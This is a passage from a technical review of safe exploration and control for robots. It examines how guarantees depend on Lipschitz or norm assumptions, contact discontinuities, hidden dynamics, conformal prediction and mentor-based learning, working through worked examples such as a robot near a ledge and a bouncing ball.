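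The theorem states that the estimate is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ. Instead of a known norm bound, it assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the program draws the random functions from too narrow a range. A deep, narrow dip between measurements is such a case. The 2024 paper also left the proof that PACSBO is safe to future work.

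The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues proves the safety of a successor algorithm. The algorithm sorts 1,000 random functions by norm, discards some of the largest (up to nearly 80 with the settings in the experiments), and uses the largest remaining norm as B. The guaranteed probability of safety is the product of the probabilities that the norm estimate and the error bounds are correct. With a permitted failure rate of 10% for the norm and 1% for the error bounds, every experiment is safe with a probability of at least 89%, and this guarantee holds with 99% confidence. In the proof, the algorithm keeps its lowest estimate so far, so new data can reduce B but never raise it.

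This proof instead assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like another random draw from the distribution that produced the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this "implies a sampling oracle", because nobody has access to the process that produced the true function, and that it essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting. The probability of safety is then an average over hypothetical machines. If the method for generating the random functions rarely produces anything like a slipping gear, the 89% figure is little evidence that a robot with one is safe.

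In tests, the algorithm underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 functions, when the theorem allowed about 20. But the researchers generated those functions in much the same way as the algorithm generates its random ones, so the assumption was close to true by design. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt was unsafe with B = 1 and failed to find the best option with B = 25. The new algorithm found the best option and stayed safe. It also improved controllers in six simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft in wind, without an unsafe trial. On a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm, it improved the controller over 30 iterations, and every experiment was safe.

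These results are a good reason to estimate the norm instead of guessing it once. The estimate can change with the data, and the number of random functions and the range of their coefficients are at least explicit choices. But someone still has to make them before the first experiment, and a poor choice can make the estimate too low. In one PACSBO test, the researchers deliberately made the range too narrow. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt, with a similarly optimistic norm, did not. However, the researchers point out that the theoretical guarantee means little in such a case, because the algorithm may be relying on a neural network's prediction of the norm.

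### Bounds from physics and simulators

Fiedler and colleagues suggest that engineers can derive a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or from accurate simulations. This is the most promising reply to the hidden-dip argument, because equations apply to states that nobody has visited. Suppose engineers know that a frictionless pendulum is between 0.5 and 0.6 metres long. The effect of gravity on its angular acceleration then changes by at most 9.8/0.5 = 19.6 per second squared for each radian, at every angle. They can get this bound by measuring the pendulum's length, without running a dangerous experiment. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend deriving the range of possible behaviour from ranges for the mass, friction and damping.

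A simulator also removes the circularity, since a simulated robot can fall as often as necessary. If engineers run the simulator many times and record the steepest slope, they can still miss a steeper dip between the runs. They can avoid this by using the simulator's equations to bound the slope over whole regions, as neural network verifiers do, which gives a proven constant for the simulator.

Even a small difference between the simulator and the real machine can change steeply between nearby points. An error that swings between −0.01 and 0.01 within a distance of 0.0002 has a slope of 100. Engineers can avoid this problem if they can bound the size of the error instead of its slope. If the simulator's predicted scores have Lipschitz constant L and are never wrong by more than ε, the real scores at two points a distance d apart differ by at most L d + 2ε. An agent can use this bound in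 place of L d. But ε has to be valid in states that the real machine has not visited, so the engineers again need a reason to trust the simulator there.

For the robot near the ledge, L depends on whether the simulator includes a worn gear. If it does, and the gear slips gradually between 10 and 10.001 degrees, L is 17,000. A measurement of the robot returning from 10 degrees to 8 then certifies only the next 0.0001 degrees. No ankle motor could position the robot that precisely, so in practice it never leans further than 10 degrees. If the simulator leaves out the wear and gives L = 1.5, the same measurement certifies leans up to about 11.3 degrees. A robot with the worn gear would fall if it tried them, though one with sound ankles would be safe. Engineers could find out whether the gear is worn by inspecting it before the robot starts to learn.

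## Systems that are not smooth, and guarantees without smoothness

Abrupt behavior can come from a defect that an inspection can reveal, such as a worn gear. But a two-legged robot in perfect condition also behaves abruptly, because its feet hit the ground at every step.

### A ball near the floor

Suppose a ball is falling towards a hard floor at 2 metres per second, and an agent measures its height and velocity every 0.05 seconds. Assume there is no gravity and the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so it travels 10 centimetres in each step. If it starts 10.01 centimetres above the floor, it is still falling at the end of the step. If it starts at 9.99 centimetres, it has just bounced and is rising. A difference of 0.2 millimetres in starting height therefore changes the next velocity by 4 metres per second, a slope of 20,000. Starting heights closer to 10 centimetres give even steeper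 slopes, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough.

No real floor is perfectly hard. Both the ball and the floor deform a little, so the velocity reverses quickly but not instantly, and the dynamics are smooth at a fine enough scale. If the floor acts as a spring with stiffness k per kilogram of ball, a ball that arrives at speed v has velocity −v cos(√k t) at time t after touching the floor. This velocity changes at a rate of at most v√k. Starting the ball higher by a small distance Δh delays the contact by Δh/v, so it changes the next velocity by at most √k Δh. The Lipschitz constant with respect to height is therefore √k.

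The last column of the table shows how far from a measured height the agent can predict the next velocity to within 1 metre per second.

| Stiffness k | Deepest compression | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 40 mm | 50 | 20 mm |
| 4 million | 1 mm | 2,000 | 0.5 mm |
| 400 million | 0.1 mm | 20,000 | 0.05 mm |
| Perfectly hard | 0 | none | 0 |

The reply is correct, but it does not make the assumption useful. In this example the certified radius is always half the depth of the compression, so if the ball and floor compress by 0.1 millimetres, the agent needs 1,000 measurements to cover 10 centimetres of height at this one speed. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a simulator for training robots, where contact stays continuous at any finite stiffness but its derivatives become more sensitive as the stiffness rises.

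Designers can also use physical knowledge to bound the size of the jump instead of its slope. A bounce adds no energy, so the ball cannot leave the floor faster than it arrived. The jump in velocity is therefore at most 4 metres per second here, and designers can add that amount to the Lipschitz bound wherever contact is possible. The agent can then handle contact as long as an unexpected bounce would do no harm.

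*Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that push objects. The method plans with a smoothed contact model and bounds how far the smoothed motion can differ from the abrupt one, since small errors at each step can add up. The method needs a contact model in advance, so the bound does not help an agent that has to discover where contact occurs.

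### What smooth models get wrong about contact

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021, *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*) measured how much harder a system is to learn when its contacts are stiffer. In a small test, neural networks trained on 20 noisy examples predicted the velocity of a falling mass one second later. Their mean squared error was about five times as large with a ground stiffness of 2,500 as with 100.

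The main experiment simulated thousands of rolls of a 10-centimetre cube and trained networks to predict its motion. On the stiffest ground, networks trained on 5,000 rolls predicted the next third of a second less accurately than networks trained on 50 rolls on the softest ground. Noise explains part of this difference, because even the exact simulator makes worse predictions on stiff ground when it starts from a slightly wrong state. But this effect accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on the stiffest ground. A hundredfold increase in data cut the gap between training and test error by a factor of more than 100 on the softer grounds, but by less than 10 on the stiffest.

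Parmar and colleagues attribute much of the problem to deep learning's tendency to pick the smoothest curve through the data. In the ball example, a network trained on a ball that bounces when it starts at 9 centimetres and keeps falling when it starts at 11 may predict that a ball starting at 10 will be at rest after one step. That never happens on a perfectly hard floor. Real contacts are also harder than the simulated ones. The cube sank up to 12 millimetres into the stiffest simulated ground, whose stiffness was close to the default in the widely used simulator MuJoCo, while many real objects deform imperceptibly. A safe learning algorithm that does well with the default settings may therefore do worse on hardware.

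Later networks have learned contact better. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites work showing that graph neural networks, which represent a system as a set of linked parts, can learn rigid contact despite earlier doubts. *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) reports that such networks can predict the motion of real objects more accurately than a conventional simulator fitted to data, even with fairly few recorded trajectories. Other researchers give the network less to learn. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that computes collisions from geometry and learns only the resulting motion. Its long predictions were more accurate than that method's, and it ran up to 55 times faster. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a robot hand is touching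 an object, rather than the contact forces, which spike too sharply to predict reliably. This work shows that the difficulty of contact is not a permanent limit on learning, but it does not provide the error bound that a safety theorem needs.

Some researchers deliberately make their models smoother than reality. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) limited the Lipschitz constant of a network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot "to improve trajectory optimization as opposed to physical accuracy", since a planner can make better use of gradients that are not steep. In some tasks where an ordinary network failed all five attempts, the smoothed one succeeded in all five. The limit applies to the network, not the robot, so it cannot serve as the L in a safety theorem.

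Moore and colleagues also found that the model's errors fit a heavy-tailed distribution better than a normal one. An error more than six times the median has a probability of about 0.005% under a normal distribution, but about 11% under the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution they used. If an agent allows for a fixed multiple of the typical error, the model's errors could therefore exceed that allowance far more often than they would under a normal distribution.

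### Friction, switches and saturation

Friction can cause jumps without any collision. Suppose a 1-kilogram box stays still until someone pushes it with more than 5 newtons, and then slides against a friction of 4 newtons. A push of 4.99 newtons does nothing, while a push of 5.01 newtons moves the box about half a metre in one second. If friction is the same before and after the box starts to slide, the distance grows gradually from zero as the push increases past 5 newtons, and the dynamics have only a kink. Designers have to know which kind of friction is present before they can choose L.

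A switch causes a jump by design. If a relay cuts the power when a motor draws more than 20 amperes, the motor's torque drops from high to zero as the current passes that threshold. Engineers usually know the threshold, so they can use a separate model on each side of it. The danger is greater when the agent has no information about the switch.

Saturation is a milder departure from smoothness. The kink where a motor reaches its maximum torque doesn't raise the Lipschitz constant, but it breaks the bounded-norm assumption for the squared-exponential kernel. A Gaussian process trained on gentle commands may then predict that a stronger command will produce more torque than the motor can deliver.

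### Hidden and changing dynamics

Suppose the robot's motors are weaker when they are hot, and the agent cannot measure their temperature. From a lean of 10 degrees, the robot recovers to 8 degrees with cool motors but tips further, to 12 degrees, with hot ones. The agent observes the same state and takes the same action in both cases, so the distance between the inputs is zero, but the outcomes differ by 4 degrees. A Lipschitz bound would require 4 ≤ L × 0, which is false for every L.

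The safety theorems would not apply if the agent treated the difference as noise, because they need noise that averages zero whatever has happened before, and motor temperature changes slowly. After a hundred trials with cool motors, the agent would be confident that the next lean would be 8 degrees, and it would have no warning before the motors became hot.

A better remedy is to include recent observations in the state, since they may reveal whether the motors are hot. But each added input multiplies the number of measurements the agent needs, and the remedy fails if the recent observations don't reveal the motors' condition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can lead to the same reward predictions but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. In one of their examples, a robot loses track of an obstacle that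 is out of sight and plans a path through it.

When dynamics change slowly, time can be another input with its own Lipschitz constant. For the earlier robot with L = 1.5, a fresh measurement at 10 degrees certifies leans up to 11.3 degrees. If wear can change the result by at most 0.1 degrees per hour, the same measurement certifies leans only up to 10.7 degrees after 10 hours and up to 10 degrees after 20. After that, it no longer certifies even a lean of 10 degrees. The agent therefore has to keep repeating each measurement before its certificate expires. If a gear tooth can break without warning, the dynamics have no Lipschitz constant in time.

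### States without a natural distance

If an agent has to decide which of ten valves to open, the valve numbers can't be used to tell which valves are alike. One could set the distance between any two different valves to 1. If safety scores lie between 0 and 1, then L = 1 is valid. But if one valve scores 0.9, the bound shows only that every other valve scores at least −0.1, which was already known because scores can't be negative.

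We can measure the distance between two images, but it can be misleading. Consider a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. If the lights get brighter and every pixel changes by 0.1, the new image is at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the original. If a black obstacle covers 9 white pixels instead, the distance is only 3. An agent that relied on this distance would treat the image with the obstacle as more similar to the original than the brighter image.

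Many agents therefore compress images into a shorter list of numbers and measure distances between those lists. Wang and colleagues warn that this compression can lose information about hazards or make it hard to inspect. If scenes with and without the obstacle produce the same list, the obstacle becomes a hidden variable. Designers could avoid this by choosing a representation in which safe and unsafe scenes are always far apart, but they would already need to know which scenes are unsafe.

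### Error bounds from past errors

*Conformal prediction* assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, instead of limiting how fast the dynamics can change. The user runs a trained model on new data and records its errors. Suppose there are 99 errors, and the 90th smallest is 0.4 degrees. If the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the probability that it is no larger than 0.4 degrees is at least 90%.

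The argument holds for any model and any dynamics, including those with jumps, as long as the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Abrupt contacts and hot motors widen the intervals but don't invalidate them if they are as common in the future as they were in the data. However, the 90% is an average over situations. If motors are hot in 5% of runs, the intervals could be wrong in all of those runs and still be right 90% of the time overall.

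Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use this idea to verify learned policies. Their program, ReCORS, trains a neural network to predict the next state, and uses errors from 1,000 runs of the policy to surround each predicted state with a region. With probability at least 90%, the regions contain the robot's entire path over K steps. The program then draws N new starting states and counts the fraction p for which no region touches an unsafe state. A theorem gives

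P(safe for K steps) ≥ (p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where α is the chance that the path leaves the regions, and the square root and δ allow for having tested only N starting states.

With the values in the experiments (α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000), this bound cannot exceed 83%, even if every predicted path is safe. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from each starting state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. Adding the two risks instead of multiplying the success rates closes this gap and lowers the maximum by less than half a percentage point. A stricter guarantee needs far more data. To limit α to 0.1% over 50 steps with a union bound, each step can have a failure probability of at most 0.002%, which requires at least 49,999 calibration runs.

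Ma and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings: a pole on a cart, a car keeping to its lane, a drone in two dimensions and one in three, a car driving to a goal among hazards, a running robot with a speed limit, and a two-dimensional drone that had to keep its distance from moving obstacles. They compared it with five other learning algorithms. On the cart, none of the five gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second, while ReCORS was safe with high probability for at least 50 steps. In some drone tests another algorithm had a similarly strong guarantee, but only because its drone hardly moved. In other settings, some of the five earned more reward than ReCORS but were much less safe. ReCORS also had very few violations over periods much longer than those it could verify.

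The data collection, however, is not safe. ReCORS first trains its model on random actions, then gathers more data with each new policy before anyone has verified it. The drones took 300,000 steps during training, and the two most complex tasks took 9 million each. Even the final policy has to run 1,000 times before its error bounds can be computed. ReCORS is therefore a way to check a finished policy, preferably one trained in an accurate simulator.

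Conformal prediction is poorly suited to exploration because an exploring agent deliberately goes where it has no data. If the robot has measured errors only at leans up to 10 degrees, its error at 11 degrees is not exchangeable with them. The past errors are the same in worlds A and B, so the intervals are too, and the robot in world B falls if it trusts them. Ma and colleagues correctly say that they assume nothing about the dynamics, but they do assume that the data are representative, and exploration breaks that assumption.

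### A formula in place of a Lipschitz bound

VELM, which fits a formula to the data, relies on the fact that most control systems can be described by equations built from common mathematical operations. If it finds the true equation of a pendulum, that equation also holds at angles the agent has never visited, so it gives more information about them than a Lipschitz bound could. But a formula that only fits the data may be badly wrong at those angles.

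This is still partly a smoothness assumption, because VELM computes the reachable states with polynomial approximations that work for smooth formulas. A continuous formula also can't reproduce the ball's bounce. Near the jump from −2 to 2 metres per second, it must be wrong by at least 2 metres per second on at least one side. VELM uses a single error range for all states, so an agent that had seen such errors would have to allow for them even when the ball was far above the floor.

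### Advice from a mentor

An agent that can ask for help does not have to discover every danger by itself. Plaut and colleagues have studied this in two papers. In the first, Plaut and colleagues write μ(x, a) for the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state x, and m(x) for the action a mentor would take there. They assume *local generalization*, which means that following advice from another state x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance to it:

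|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor from the mentor's answers. Before taking an action, it finds the nearest state in which the mentor recommended that action, and queries the mentor if that state is too far away.

If μ is Lipschitz continuous with constant L and the mentor always chooses the best action, local generalization holds with constant 2L. But it can also hold when μ is not smooth. If the mentor would tell the robot to step back from the ledge at every lean, the left-hand side is zero. It then does not matter how suddenly the gear slips, because the agent only needs to know what to do, not what would have happened otherwise. The assumption fails where the right action changes abruptly and the old one becomes fatal. If advice for a lean of 10 degrees is safe at that angle but certain to cause a fall at 10.001, L must be at least 1,000.

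Plaut and colleagues prove that smooth risks are not enough to guarantee safety. Their proof divides the states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, but knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help an agent predict it in the next. With 1,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability at most 0.05%. An agent that asks for help in only a few sections has to guess in the others, and will be wrong half the time. Over 100,000 steps, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 4 in a million, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The positive theorem therefore also requires a mentor whose policy is simple enough to learn.

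The follow-up paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some errors are permanent. As the number of steps grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its requests for help become rarer. The agent does not need resets or an initial safe set, because the mentor provides the first safe actions.

For this result, local generalization has to apply to the dynamics. The probabilities of the next states under the mentor's action and under advice borrowed from another state may differ by at most L times the distance between the two states. This is stricter than Lipschitz continuity in one respect, because a sudden switch in the mentor's actions can break the assumption even when the dynamics are smooth. Suppose a mentor brakes when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away and otherwise keeps driving at the same speed. At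 20.01 metres, the advice from 19.99 metres is to brake, which leads to a clearly different speed. The probabilities then differ by almost 1 over a distance of 0.02 metres, so L must be about 50. Closer pairs of states require ever larger values, so no finite L works, even though both actions may be safe at that distance from the obstacle.

Plaut and colleagues reply that the distance can come from any description of the situation, not just from physical measurements. In their example, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the full description, but it must be able to tell exactly how far each new state is from the familiar ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The smoothness assumption therefore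 depends on the detector measuring distance correctly. If the detector classifies a robot with a worn gear as familiar, the agent won't ask for help.

They also say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. With n state variables, the bound on the number of requests over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For six variables and a million steps, this is about 370,000 requests, ignoring constant factors. With the same six variables, halving the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe takes roughly 16,000 times as many steps.

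Both theorems compare the agent only with its mentor. A mentor who knows about the worn gear can keep the robot away from 11 degrees without anyone having to test that lean. If the mentor does not know about the gear and would also lean the robot that far, the robot can fall and both theorems still hold.
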